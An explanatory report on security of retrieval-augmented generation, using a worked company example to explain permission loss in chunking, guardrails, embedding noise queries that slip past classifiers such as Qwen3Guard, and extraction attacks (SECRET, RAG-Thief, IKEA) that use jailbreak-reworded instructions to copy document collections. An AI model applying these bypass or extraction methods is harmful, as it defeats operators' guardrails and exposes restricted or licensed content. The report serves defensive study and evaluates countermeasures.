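# Crafted queries and mixed permitted-and-forbidden requests in retrieval-augmented generation

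## What is a retrieval-augmented system, and what counts as restricted content?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering a question by searching a document collection and giving the results to a large language model as context. On its own, a language model can draw only on its training data, which ends at some date and excludes a firm's internal files. Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, trace the method to a team at Facebook AI Research in 2020. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, call it the default way to adapt a model to knowledge not stored in its parameters.

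A useful document collection usually contains material that some of its users are not allowed to see. A file server handles this by refusing to open restricted files for those users. A RAG system instead writes new text from what its search retrieves, and can easily lose the original documents' permissions in the process. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026), an engineering account of a customer project, describes this problem for SharePoint, the company's document-sharing product. Search indexes and retrieval layers do not natively support SharePoint's access lists, so the engineers had to transfer the lists themselves.

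This report uses one example throughout. A company runs an assistant that answers employees' questions from four documents: a leave policy and a severance formula that everyone may read, a salary table for HR only, and a restructuring memo for the board only. An employee who belongs to neither HR nor the board asks, "How much parental leave do I get, and which teams will the restructuring close?" The company is willing to answer the first question, but the answer to the second is in the restructuring memo, which this employee may not read.

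### One question through the pipeline

Before anyone submits a query, an indexing program cuts each document into chunks, passages that the system stores and retrieves as one unit. As Mu and colleagues explain, large chunks blur several ideas together and small ones break a thought in the middle. Chunking also separates a passage from its surroundings, including any "board only" stamp on the first page. Microsoft warns in its Azure AI Search documentation that the indexing process must copy a document's sensitivity label onto every chunk, or the service does not filter the chunks.

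When the employee's question arrives, many systems first rewrite it. Users type short, ambiguous questions and seldom phrase them the way the documents phrase the answer, so a rewriter may expand the question, restate it or break it into parts. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test bench for attacks on RAG systems, includes a rewriter that turns one question into several varied ones to widen the search. For the employee, it might produce one query about parental leave entitlement and another about team closures. The system then searches using words the employee didn't type.

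Next comes the embedding. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. The indexing program has already done this for every chunk, and the system now does it for the query. The retriever, the component that selects chunks, compares the query's vector with the stored ones. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

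cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which you get by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. The bottom is the product of their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result ranges from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when both vectors point in the same direction. Dividing by the lengths leaves only direction to matter, so doubling every number in a vector doesn't change the result.

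Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with a clear meaning. Suppose there are only three, standing roughly for leave, job cuts and pay. Suppose also that each document forms a single chunk and that the system embeds the employee's whole question as one vector, (2, 2, 1). The length of that vector is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3. The leave policy's vector is (8, 1, 4), which has a length of 9. The dot product of the two vectors is 16 + 2 + 4 = 22, so their cosine similarity is 22/(3 × 9), or about 0.81.

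| Document | Who may read it | Vector | Cosine similarity to the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave policy | Everyone | (8, 1, 4) | 22 / (3 × 9) = 0.81 |
| Restructuring memo | The board | (0, 4, 3) | 11 / (3 × 5) = 0.73 |
| Severance formula | Everyone | (0, 3, 4) | 10 / (3 × 5) = 0.67 |
| Salary table | HR | (0, 0, 5) | 5 / (3 × 5) = 0.33 |

The retriever keeps the k highest-scoring chunks, called the top-k. With k = 2, it keeps the leave policy and the board's memo. The retriever is working as designed, because the employee asked about the restructuring, the memo is the document about it, and the formula has no term for who is asking.

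Tang and colleagues describe keyword search as a strong alternative to embedding search that takes little compute and is often more reliable for names and identifiers. They also describe hybrid systems that merge the two rankings. Keyword scores, like embedding scores, don't depend on who is asking.

A second model, the reranker, may now reorder the candidates. It processes the question together with each candidate chunk and scores the pair, which is slower but more precise than the retriever's method of embedding the question and chunks separately. If the retriever had passed on three candidates and the reranker kept two, the memo would very likely be one of them, because no other document shows which teams will close. Better ranking therefore makes the leak more likely here, unless a permission check has removed the memo.

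The system then assembles the prompt. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) sets out a formal threat model in which the original query q and the retrieved set D_q form an augmented query q′ = (q, D_q), and the language model G produces the answer y = G(q′). In practice this mostly means pasting the chunks and the question into one long text. The leave policy and the memo both appear in it as ordinary paragraphs, and the model writes an answer from both and from what it learned in training.

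Many systems screen the answer before the user sees it, and often screen the question before the search. The usual tool is a guardrail, a classifier that can block a query or an answer. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a documentation page for its guardrail library, lists checks on the input, the retrieved chunks and the output, and notes that input and output checks are the most common.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes a working assistant whose guardrail averages the cosine similarity between the query and the retrieved chunks and rejects the query if the average falls below 0.3. A second check, with a threshold of 0.5, applies to the answer. These checks are meant to keep the assistant within the railway domain and to stop off-topic, invented or unauthorized content. The design makes sense for staying on topic, but it may not stop unauthorized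 content. A question about a secret document in the collection will tend to resemble the collection. In the toy example, the two retrieved chunks average 0.77, far above the 0.3 threshold, though real scores would differ. An answer taken faithfully from the memo is also neither off-topic nor invented.

In newer, "agentic" systems, the language model decides as it works whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Tang and colleagues point out that the stages stay the same and only their order is no longer fixed. One question from the employee may then lead to several searches that nobody wrote in advance.

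### Three kinds of restricted content

In *SoK*, a systematic review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) found that many discuss data leakage but few specify which form they protect against. The distinction matters because a control that works for one kind of restriction can be useless for another. "Restricted" can mean that the user may not read the content, that the user may read it but not copy it out, or that the operator has forbidden the topic.

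The employee may not read the salary table or the memo. The company knows who logged in, and the access list names the permitted readers, so a program can compare the two exactly and withhold the chunk from the model, however the employee words the question. Letting a language model decide gives up that exactness. *ARBITER* (2025) presents a filter that uses language models to enforce access by job role, and reports 85% accuracy on a synthetic set of roles and a set of documents. That is roughly one wrong decision in seven, which is hard to defend if the filter is the only barrier protecting salaries.

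Bodea and colleagues also distinguish private information, such as a person's medical history, from confidential information, which people share on the understanding that it stays secret. By this definition, the salary table is private and the memo is confidential. The distinction may matter a lot in law, but the same control applies to both documents, and Bodea and colleagues treat both kinds of information together.

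Content that users may consult but not copy poses a different problem, because the user passes the permission check. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define "protected knowledge" as content that may support an answer but that the system must not reveal beyond what a disclosure policy permits. None of the company's four documents is of this kind, but a legal handbook that the company licensed for the same assistant would be. Employees could ask anything about it, and the publisher would object only if someone copied the text. There is a clear motive to copy it. Zhang and colleagues observe that good collections are valuable assets because they are expensive to build and need expert labour.

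No single answer need do much harm here. A paragraph of the handbook is what the company paid for, and the loss comes from a few hundred paragraphs collected one question at a time. A control has to watch how much text goes out, and how literally, over a whole series of queries. Few do. Xu and colleagues counted 64 papers mainly about attacks and 56 mainly about defences; 31 of the attacks pursue an aggregate effect over many queries or records, while only 2 of the defences guard against one. (The count includes attacks that corrupt answers as well as those that copy content, so it overstates the gap for copying alone, though probably not by enough to close it.)

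Topic bans apply to every reader and to any amount of content. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, the documentation for a guardrail service from Amazon's cloud division, gives the example of a bank that may want its assistant to avoid investment advice. The operator gives each forbidden topic a name, a definition of up to 200 characters and, optionally, up to five sample phrases. The guardrail compares prompts and answers with the definitions and returns a fixed message when it detects a match.

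A permission check cannot enforce a ban on a topic such as investment advice, because a language model can produce that advice from its training without retrieving any documents. The ban has to act on the meaning of the text, which requires a classifier, and classifiers make mistakes on text at the edges of a topic. AWS advises operators to define topics precisely and not to use them to catch particular names or words. Under that advice, an operator could ban "the restructuring" as a subject but would need another tool to block every mention of one team.

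One document can fall under two of these restrictions. If the company also forbade its assistant to discuss the restructuring with anyone, a board member could open the memo on the file server, but the assistant would not answer questions about it. For the employee, the restriction on reading the memo is enough to make the question a mixed query, meaning a single request with at least one permitted part and at least one forbidden part. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), which concerns assistants that query company databases, calls the same situation partial authorization. A guardrail that blocks the whole message protects the memo but also withholds the parental leave figure, which the employee had a right to know.

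### What the attacker can do

The attacker considered here can only send queries and see the answers. Arzanipour and colleagues call this a black-box adversary, who cannot inspect the model's parameters or the embeddings. *Connect the Dots* (2026), a study of how to copy a collection by querying the system, sets the same limits. Its attacker behaves like a normal user, sees no retrieval scores or document identifiers, and cannot alter the retriever or add to the collection. Query manipulation means wording or altering a query so that the system retrieves or reveals restricted content, without changing the collection.

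These limits restrict an attacker less than they seem to. *Connect the Dots* assumes that the attacker knows the general subject of the collection, because product descriptions and welcome pages often reveal it. Employees know more than that. Arzanipour and colleagues call an adversary "informed" if they know part of the document store, which includes any employee who has read the leave policy. An employee may also have heard office rumours about a restructuring.

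*Connect the Dots* counts paraphrases, summaries and factual statements drawn from retrieved documents as leakage, along with verbatim text. By this definition, an assistant that names one team that will close has leaked information from the memo.

The person asking also doesn't have to mean any harm. The employee's question is an ordinary one from someone worried about a job, but the pipeline processes it the same way as a deliberate attempt to reach the memo. A system that catches only suspicious wording would let the question through.

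Planting documents in the collection, usually called poisoning, is a separate attack because the attacker must be able to write to the database. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) contrasts this with leakage attacks, which need only query access. Hiding instructions in documents is also separate, because the manipulation comes from whoever wrote the retrieved text, and the person asking may be the victim.

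## How can a query retrieve documents that its words do not appear to ask for?

A guardrail classifies a query's text, while a retriever that searches by embedding compares only the query's vector with the stored ones. Suppose the company bans the restructuring as a topic, and its guardrail blocks the employee's question, which had the vector (2, 2, 1) in the toy example. Any other text with that vector would retrieve the same two chunks, the leave policy and the board's memo, even if the guardrail found nothing in it to block.

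An embedding model learns from ordinary writing where to place texts. That training doesn't determine where a string of random-looking fragments should go, but the model still gives it a vector. Since there are vastly more possible strings than meaningful sentences, some nonsense strings will probably land near a real question. Tests are needed to show how near they land and whether anyone can find them.

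### From semantic collisions to altered queries

In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) studied what they call semantic collisions, which are pairs of unrelated texts that a language-processing model scores as similar. They describe these as the inverse of adversarial examples, where two nearly identical inputs produce very different outputs.

One of their tests used 50 search topics and a system for ranking news articles. For each topic, they took irrelevant articles ranked between 900th and 1,000th and inserted a collision into each. Nonsense collisions lifted almost half of the articles into the top ten, while collisions that had to resemble natural text lifted 12%. The attacker in this test knew the ranking model completely and could edit the documents, which the attacker considered here cannot do. But changing the query can also create a false match, and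 later work did this.

In *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) added a short prefix to ordinary questions to make the retriever return a chosen wrong passage instead of the right one. They tested this method, called gradient guided prompt perturbation (GGPP), on four embedding models with questions about film actors, basketball players, books and Nobel laureates. They kept only questions for which the retriever had originally found the right passage. The chosen wrong passage reached the top ten in 20% to 89% of cases and first place in 11% to 72%, depending on the model and the subject.

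GGPP causes factual errors, but it is much less useful for reading secrets, because the attacker needs the text of the passage that the prefix should retrieve. An employee who already had the text of the memo would have little reason to attack the assistant. Attackers can also steer retrieval towards documents they have never seen, but that takes a series of queries, which the next section covers.

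*RAG-Pull* (Stambolic, Dhar and Cavigelli, 2025) describes an attack on assistants that write code. The attacker inserts hidden characters into queries or code repositories to redirect the retriever towards malicious code. These characters change the text's vector but not its visible appearance, so a person reading the query would see nothing wrong. The victim may well be the user, who receives the malicious code.

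Xu and colleagues group GGPP and RAG-Pull with attacks on the ranking or on the retriever itself. Only 5 of the 64 attack papers in their survey are in this group, while 42 are about planting content in the collection. Most of what follows rests on a single study.

### Replacing the whole query with noise

GGPP and RAG-Pull both lead the retriever to something the attacker has picked. In *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026) instead ask whether a meaningless string can replace an entire query when the attacker knows nothing about the collection.

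Gupta and colleagues start from a natural query and search for a piece of noise whose vector is as close as possible to the query's. The search uses no documents, rankings or guardrail decisions, and they fix the noise query before running it against a collection. Their main measure, preservation, is the share of cases in which the natural query's top result also ranks first, or in the top five, for the noise query.

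The main text experiments used three embedding models, BGE-base, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and Jina v5 Nano. Preservation was highest when the system only had to sort a request into one of a fixed list of intents. In that task, the top result stayed first for 83% to 90% of queries and in the top five for about 99%. Rates were lower for document search, which is closer to what a RAG system does. On SciFact, a collection for checking scientific claims, the top document stayed first for 53% to 64% of queries and in the top five for 80% to 89%. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, it stayed first for 30% to 44% and in the top five for 56% to 77%.

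Searching an assistant's memory of past conversations gave similar results (38% to 66% for first place), although each query there had its own pool of records. Searching for photographs by caption worked worst, at 15% to 27%.

Two controls suggest that these results are not accidental. Random strings of the same kind, generated without a search, almost never retrieved the right document. On SciFact, they put the natural query's top document in the top five for at most 0.3% of queries. Shuffling the pieces of a finished noise query also removed most of its effect. With BGE-base on SciFact, the share of queries that kept the same top document fell from 53% to 6%. The effect therefore depends on how the pieces are arranged, and that arrangement is specific to one query.

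Moving to a larger Qwen3 embedding model did not close the gap. First-place preservation on SciFact rose from 60% with the 0.6-billion-parameter version to 68% with the 8-billion-parameter version. The effect varies a lot between models, though. Four other models, all of which produce one vector per text, gave between 28% and 45% on the same test.

### Getting past the guardrail

For the safety tests, Gupta and colleagues ran harmful requests through guardrails from three developers, both as natural queries and as their noise versions. Among the natural queries that a guardrail blocked, they counted the cases where the noise version got through and also retrieved an item from the same harm category as the natural query's top result. Each benchmark supplied 500 queries, and the ranges below cover the different embedding models.

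| Guardrail | Benchmark | Natural queries blocked | Noise queries blocked | Bypass with matching category in first place | Bypass with matching category in top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | SALAD-Bench (text) | 85.6% | 1.0–2.0% | 40.7–60.0% | 71.5–90.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 99.0% | 1.0–2.0% | 66.1–82.2% | 89.1–96.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | T2I-RiskyPrompt (text query, image results) | 49.0% | 0.0–0.6% | 77.1–78.0% | 93.1–94.3% |
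| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | SALAD-Bench (text) | 81.4% | 14.2–27.4% | 35.9–48.6% | 64.1–69.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | PKU-SafeRLHF (text) | 98.6% | 17.0–25.6% | 55.0–62.9% | 71.4–76.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | T2I-RiskyPrompt (text query, image results) | 46.4% | 0.8–2.6% | 73.3–78.9% | 90.9–92.7% |
| ShieldGemma 2-4B | T2I-RiskyPrompt (image query, image results) | 19.8% | 0.0% | 76.8% | 93.9% |

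The guardrails are designed to detect harmful meaning, and a string of fragments has almost no meaning, so letting the noise queries through was not a malfunction. Random strings also got through almost every time. Granite Guardian blocked up to 27% of the noise queries but at most 0.6% of the random strings. Apparently, the noise queries retain some trace of the original request, and this guardrail detects part of it.

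I would trust the first-place column more than the last one, because a harm category is a loose target and an unrelated query will sometimes match it by luck when there are five results to choose from. The random-string retrieval controls don't measure how often this happens, since they come from the ordinary benchmarks, where the target was an exact item. On SALAD-Bench with the Qwen3 model, first-place preservation of the category rose from 18% to 44% as the search raised the average similarity between noise and query from 0.70 to 0.83, so luck accounts for at most the initial 18%. I would also be somewhat cautious about the ShieldGemma row, which rests on only about 99 blocked queries.

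In a separate test, Gupta and colleagues ran 50 noise queries through a whole pipeline. Qwen3Guard screened each query, the image-and-text model CLIP searched 10,000 images, and a vision-language model described the top result. Half the images came from T2I-RiskyPrompt and half from a collection of harmless photographs. For 45 of the 50 queries, the top image was sexual. Qwen3Guard flagged 38 of the 50 written descriptions.

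The sample was small, at fifty noise queries. It also favoured the attack, because every query had already passed the guardrail and every matching caption had already failed it. The 90% therefore measures retrieval after a successful bypass. More encouragingly, a guardrail that flags 38 descriptions when it checks the output could have blocked those 38 answers. But in at least seven other cases, the system retrieved a sexual image and the check did not flag the description.

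The test also avoids a difficulty that a text assistant would face, because the vision-language model received the image and a fixed request to describe it, without the noise query. In the pipeline of the previous section, the language model would receive the retrieved chunks together with the user's gibberish question. It might summarize the chunks or ask the user to rephrase, but none of these studies measured which.

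### How much can a score change?

Gupta and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for why noise works on documents that played no part in making it. The mathematics is short. Let Q be the vector of the natural query, Q* the vector of the noise query and A the vector of any document, all scaled to length 1. Their dot products are then cosine similarities. Write c for the similarity between the two queries, so c = Q · Q*. The squared distance between the two queries is

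|Q − Q*|² = Q · Q − 2(Q · Q*) + Q* · Q* = 1 − 2c + 1 = 2 − 2c

so the distance itself is √(2 − 2c). The document's score changes by Q · A − Q* · A, which equals (Q − Q*) · A. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths. Since A has length 1,

|Q · A − Q* · A| ≤ √(2 − 2c)

This holds for every document in every collection, including ones the attacker has never seen. The ranking can still change, because in the worst case the top document's score falls by √(2 − 2c) and the runner-up's rises by the same amount. The top result is therefore guaranteed to stay first only if its lead is greater than 2√(2 − 2c).

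If c = 0.98, the distance is √0.04 = 0.2, so no score moves by more than 0.2, and a lead above 0.4 is safe. If c = 0.85, the distance is √0.30, or about 0.55, and a lead must exceed about 1.10 to be safe.

| Similarity c between the queries | Largest possible change in a score | Lead that guarantees first place |
|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| 0.93 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

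These leads are very large. The average similarities in the main text experiments ran from about 0.72 to 0.93. At a similarity of 0.85, a top document scoring 0.86 would need a runner-up below −0.23, which no realistic collection would have. In the company's example, the leave policy leads the memo by only 0.08. Rearranging the condition gives c > 1 − (lead)²/8, so the guarantee would apply only if c were above 0.999.

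So the guarantee barely applies to the noise queries that Gupta and colleagues made. Their worked example uses c = 0.99 and a lead of 0.40, both far more favorable than the values in their data. They do state that no similarity below 1 can guarantee that the top document stays first in every possible collection. The high preservation rates are an empirical finding that the theorem doesn't predict.

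In one of their published examples, a user asks for a flight from JFK airport, and the system has to pick a software tool. The noise query has a similarity of 0.952 to this request. At that similarity, the required lead would be 0.62, but the actual lead is 0.025. The noise query still retrieves the same five tools in the same order.

It works much better than the bound guarantees, partly because the scores change far less than the bound allows. For intent sorting with BGE-base, where c averaged 0.85, the score of the original top result fell in about 80% of cases, by a median of 0.04, and rose in the rest, by a median of 0.018. The bound would have allowed a change of 0.54. To reach the worst case, the whole difference between the two queries would have to point along one document's vector, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions it mostly points elsewhere. Documents on similar subjects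 also have similar vectors, so the scores of the top document and its rivals tend to rise or fall together. This explanation is plausible, but it describes typical behaviour and does not guarantee it.

### What weakens the attack

The attacker needs the system's embedding model or an exact copy, because noise made for one model mostly fails on another. On SciFact, noise made for BGE-base kept the top document in first place for 53% of queries on BGE-base, 2% on the Qwen3 model and 3% on Jina. In 2020, Song and colleagues likewise found that none of their collisions transferred between two models with different pretraining.

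A company that builds its own embedding model, or keeps its choice secret, gets some protection from this, but I wouldn't rely on it heavily. Many popular embedding models are free to download, and an attacker who has the right one needs little computing time. Gupta and colleagues made noise for 500 queries in 40 to 128 minutes on one data-centre graphics processor. An attacker who didn't know the model could prepare noise for several likely candidates and try each, though Gupta and colleagues only mention this possibility and did not test it.

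Query rewriting, a step in many RAG systems, may happen to weaken this effect. The experiments omitted that step and fed the noise directly to the embedding model. If shuffling the fragments destroys most of the effect, rewriting them probably would too, although this is also untested.

Changing how the system matches queries to documents has a larger measured effect. A late-interaction retriever keeps one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) instead of one for the whole text. It finds the best match in the document for each query token and adds up the scores. When Gupta and colleagues made noise specifically for ColBERTv2, a retriever of this type, the top result stayed first for only 11% to 23% of queries across four benchmarks.

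Reranking did better still, because the reranker works from the query's text and a good vector no longer helps the noise after the shortlist is made. When a separate reranker reordered the top 100 candidates from BGE-base, first-place preservation fell to between 2% and 3%. With a second pairing of retriever and reranker, it was between 1% and 14%. Reranking therefore helps the company against noise, although the previous section showed that it makes a leak more likely when the employee asks about the restructuring in plain words.

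Reranking may not be a complete defense, for two reasons. First, the noise in this test targeted only the retriever, but an attacker can also target the reranker. The news-ranking model that Song and colleagues fooled was a second-stage ranker. Second, a reranker only reorders its shortlist. In a large collection, the 100 candidates nearest to a forbidden question may all be about the forbidden topic, so any order would serve the attacker. The reranking test counted exact items on ordinary benchmarks, so it can't settle whether this happens.

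The simplest defence is to reject gibberish. An off-the-shelf classifier for nonsense text caught every text noise query on all three safety benchmarks, which reduced the bypass rate to zero. It wrongly rejected 1.0% of the natural queries on two benchmarks and 4.4% on the third. False alarms might be more common in a workplace assistant, since people paste in part numbers, error codes and half-finished sentences, but it is still the first defence to try. A minimum similarity score, like the 0.3 threshold in the railway assistant, would be a poor substitute, since on SciFact with the Qwen3 model the noise lowered the median score of the top document only from 0.66 to 0.56.

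The defence will last only if no one can make noise that reads like language. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether this is possible and don't claim that their noise can evade such filters. The older work by Song and colleagues gives some grounds for worry. They filtered text by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model, and easily removed their nonsense collisions. But a filter strict enough to catch 90% of the natural-looking collisions also discarded 14% of real text in the news search and 94% in a dialogue task. However, the natural-looking collisions were weaker, and they were placed inside documents.

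Hu and colleagues instead trained a detector on the embedding model's internal activations. It distinguished GGPP prefixes from harmless ones with precision mostly above 85%. They trained and tested it on the same attack, with 200 examples per dataset, so it remains unclear how well it would detect a different one. Such a detector also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents its embedding model from a cloud provider may not have.

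### Forbidden topics and protected documents

The safety tests concern forbidden topics. Their benchmarks label items by type of harm, and none contains a document that only some users may read. The bypass rates are therefore not evidence that noise can expose the board's memo to a user who may not read it.

In pre-filtering, the system removes the chunks that the employee isn't allowed to read, then searches the rest. The retriever ranks only the leave policy and the severance formula, and no query vector can change that set. The best possible noise query has c = 1 and behaves exactly like the natural question, which can't retrieve the memo either. This assumes that the filter is correct and that it depends on who has logged in, not on the wording of the query.

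The company is exposed if it puts the memo in a collection that every employee can search and relies on a guardrail to block questions about the restructuring. The guardrail then serves as the permission check, but it examines only the text.

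## How can a series of queries copy out a document collection?

Pre-filtering keeps the restructuring memo from the employee, but it doesn't protect the licensed legal handbook, which every employee may search. Suppose the handbook is split into 1,000 chunks and someone wants to leave the company with a copy. Copying it would take a long series of queries, which security researchers call an extraction attack.

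*External Data Extraction Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into two problems. The retriever has to return chunks that the attacker hasn't seen yet, and the model has to reproduce them closely enough to count as a copy. The attacker gains little if every search returns the same ten paragraphs, or if the model refuses to repeat the new ones.

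They then split each attack query into three parts. The retrieval trigger is the text that steers the search. The extraction instruction tells the model to repeat what the search returned. The jailbreak operator rewords that instruction so that a model with orders or training to refuse will comply anyway. The i-th query is

pᵢ = J(e) ⊕ tᵢ

where e is the extraction instruction, J the jailbreak operator, tᵢ the trigger, and ⊕ means joining the texts. Only the trigger carries an index. The attacker can settle the wording of the instruction once and keep it, while the trigger has to change with every query.

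### Random queries and diminishing returns

*The Good and the Bad*, by Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, and *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, by Qi, Zhang and colleagues, established the threat in 2024. He and colleagues describe both studies as combining a plain instruction to repeat the context with randomly chosen triggers, without trying to get around refusals. According to *SNAPRAG*, by Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026), Zeng and colleagues took their triggers from a public archive of web pages, and Qi and colleagues took theirs from a public set of questions. Even with this crude method, Qi and colleagues made 25 deployed custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that people set up for their own purposes) leak stored content with no more than two queries.

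Leaking some text within two queries is far from copying the whole collection. A query that takes no account of earlier answers often retrieves chunks the attacker already has. In *ALDEN*, Lyu, He and colleagues (2026) reran the attack by Zeng and colleagues on GPT-4 with a collection of medical dialogues. Their 250 queries, each retrieving three chunks, leaked 750 chunks, of which only 153 were distinct.

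Some repetition is unavoidable, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose a collection has N chunks, each query retrieves k different ones, and every chunk is equally likely to be among them. A given chunk escapes one query with probability 1 − k/N. If the queries are independent, it escapes all n of them with probability (1 − k/N)ⁿ. The share of the collection that the attacker can expect to have seen is therefore

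coverage(n) = 1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

If the handbook has N = 1,000 chunks and each query returns k = 10, the expected coverage after 100 queries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Those queries return 1,000 chunks in total, which would cover the whole handbook if none repeated. The first query returns ten new chunks, the 101st returns 3.7 on average, and the 301st returns 0.5. Expected coverage reaches half after 69 queries, but it takes about 687 for the expected number of missing chunks to fall to one.

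In a real collection the chunks aren't equally likely. Some resemble many kinds of text, and others resemble almost nothing an outsider would type. Suppose that 200 popular chunks fill nine of the ten places in every search and the other 800 share the tenth. A popular chunk then has a 9/200 chance of appearing in each search, and an unpopular one has a 1/800 chance, so

coverage(n) = 0.2 × [1 − (1 − 9/200)ⁿ] + 0.8 × [1 − (1 − 1/800)ⁿ]

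| Queries sent | Random, all chunks equally likely | Random, 200 popular chunks | No repeats at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39.5% | 22.8% | 50% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 29.2% | 100% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 37.7% | 100% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 45.0% | 100% |

The proportions are invented, but the uneven column is much closer to what happens in practice. He and colleagues tried random triggers on 1,000 medical dialogues with k = 10, using an instruction that the model refused only 7% of the time. They extracted 20.8% of the dialogues after 100 queries and 32.5% after 300. Refusals and imperfect copies explain some of the shortfall from 95%, but uneven retrieval probably explains most of it.

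### Steering by what has already leaked

An attacker can do better by using each answer to choose the next query. RAG-Thief, which Jiang, Pan and colleagues published in 2024, gives a leaked passage to a language model and has it write plausible continuations, which it uses in the next queries. According to *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), the intuition is that a query resembling the text next to a stored passage will probably retrieve that passage. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) also automates the search with an open-source language model, and tries to maximize the attacker's estimate of how much of the collection has been copied.

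In 2024, Cohen and colleagues instead proposed pushing each new query's vector as far as possible from everything already extracted. According to He and colleagues, this tends to fail. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a point far from the known chunks is usually far from all the others too, and the known ones may still be the nearest. In He and colleagues' tests without defences, the method extracted 15% to 16% of the medical dialogues from three of the four models, while the random triggers of Zeng and colleagues extracted about 23%. The two attacks also word their instructions differently, which may explain part of the difference.

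He and colleagues built an attack, SECRET, on the assumption that related documents sit in clusters. It sends random natural text until something new leaks. A language model then blends the leaked document with unrelated text to make a trigger that targets the same cluster without repeating the old query. When the cluster stops producing new documents, SECRET goes back to random text. One language model proposes rewordings of the instruction, and another scores how well they worked. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, preparing the instruction this way took fewer than 16 queries on average.

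The main experiments used 1,000 medical dialogues and 1,000 emails from the Enron archive, with ten documents retrieved per query. The limit was 300 queries, three times the minimum needed to retrieve every document. A document counted as extracted if the copy was within a normalized edit distance of 0.1, meaning that roughly one character in ten could differ. He and colleagues ran each attack with and without a defensive instruction, a line in the operator's system prompt that forbids the model to disclose retrieved text. The table shows the share of medical dialogues extracted.

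| Model | Zeng and colleagues, no defence | Zeng and colleagues, defence | RAG-Thief, no defence | RAG-Thief, defence | SECRET, no defence | SECRET, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 36.5% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.5% | 1.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% | 49.1% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 0.0% | 39.2% | 0.0% | 48.3% | 45.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.6% | 8.0% | 44.7% | 0.0% | 48.7% | 49.4% |

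One sentence from the operator stopped RAG-Thief completely but made almost no difference to SECRET. On the emails, SECRET extracted between 32% and 37% whether or not the sentence was present.

The paper's abstract contrasts SECRET's 35% extraction rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 0% for every other attack. This contrast holds only with the defensive instruction. Without it, the attack by Zeng and colleagues extracted 7.6% of the dialogues and 24.5% of the emails from the same model. The paper also states that Claude refused nearly all the earlier attacks even with no defence, but its results tables show refusal rates between 0% and 45%.

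A breakdown for GPT-4o mini shows what each part of SECRET contributes. With a plain instruction the model refused every query, and nothing leaked. Rewording the instruction brought extraction with random triggers to the 32.5% mentioned above, and adding the full steering method raised it to 54.2%. In the first 100 queries, steering recovered 281 dialogues where random text recovered 208. In the next 200 it recovered 261 where random text recovered 117. So steering helps most once random queries have started to run dry, although its own yield also fell, from 2.8 new dialogues per query to 1.3. (SECRET scored only 45.7% on the same model and dialogues in the main results, so small differences between these figures mean little.)

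In their theory, He and colleagues model random queries with a close approximation to the first formula above, and steered queries with a straight line, meaning a constant number of new documents per query. If that number were five for the handbook, the steered attack would start behind and overtake the random one after about 160 queries. In the experiments, SECRET led from early on, and its yield didn't stay constant. The theory assumes that random queries reach every document equally well, which would explain why it overestimates their early yield.

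### Ordinary questions and estimated topics

All these attacks tell the model to repeat its context, an unusual request that a filter or the model itself may detect. IKEA, the attack in *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), omits that instruction. It sends questions that an ordinary user might ask and saves the answers. In the framework's terms, its queries consist almost entirely of the retrieval trigger.

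IKEA starts from the general topic of the collection, which Wang and colleagues assume is public. A language model lists concepts related to the topic but not too similar to one another, and turns them into questions. If a question gets a refusal or an unrelated answer, the attack becomes less likely to pick similar concepts again. If it gets a useful answer, the attack picks a next concept that is fairly close to that answer but as far as possible from the question. With the handbook, a question about notice periods might produce an answer that mentions garden leave, which the next question would then ask about. The chain ends when questions or answers begin to repeat.

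Wang and colleagues tested IKEA on two models, LLaMA-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-v3, and five collections, from 1,270 rows about Pokémon to 5.33 million rows of open-domain text. They report that it extracted over 91% of the text chunks with a 96% success rate while evading the defences they tried. The 91% can hardly be a share of every collection. Extracting that much of their 112,000-row healthcare collection would take more than 10,000 queries even if each one returned ten new rows. Since the attack is meant for a limited query budget, the figure more likely describes the chunks its queries could have reached.

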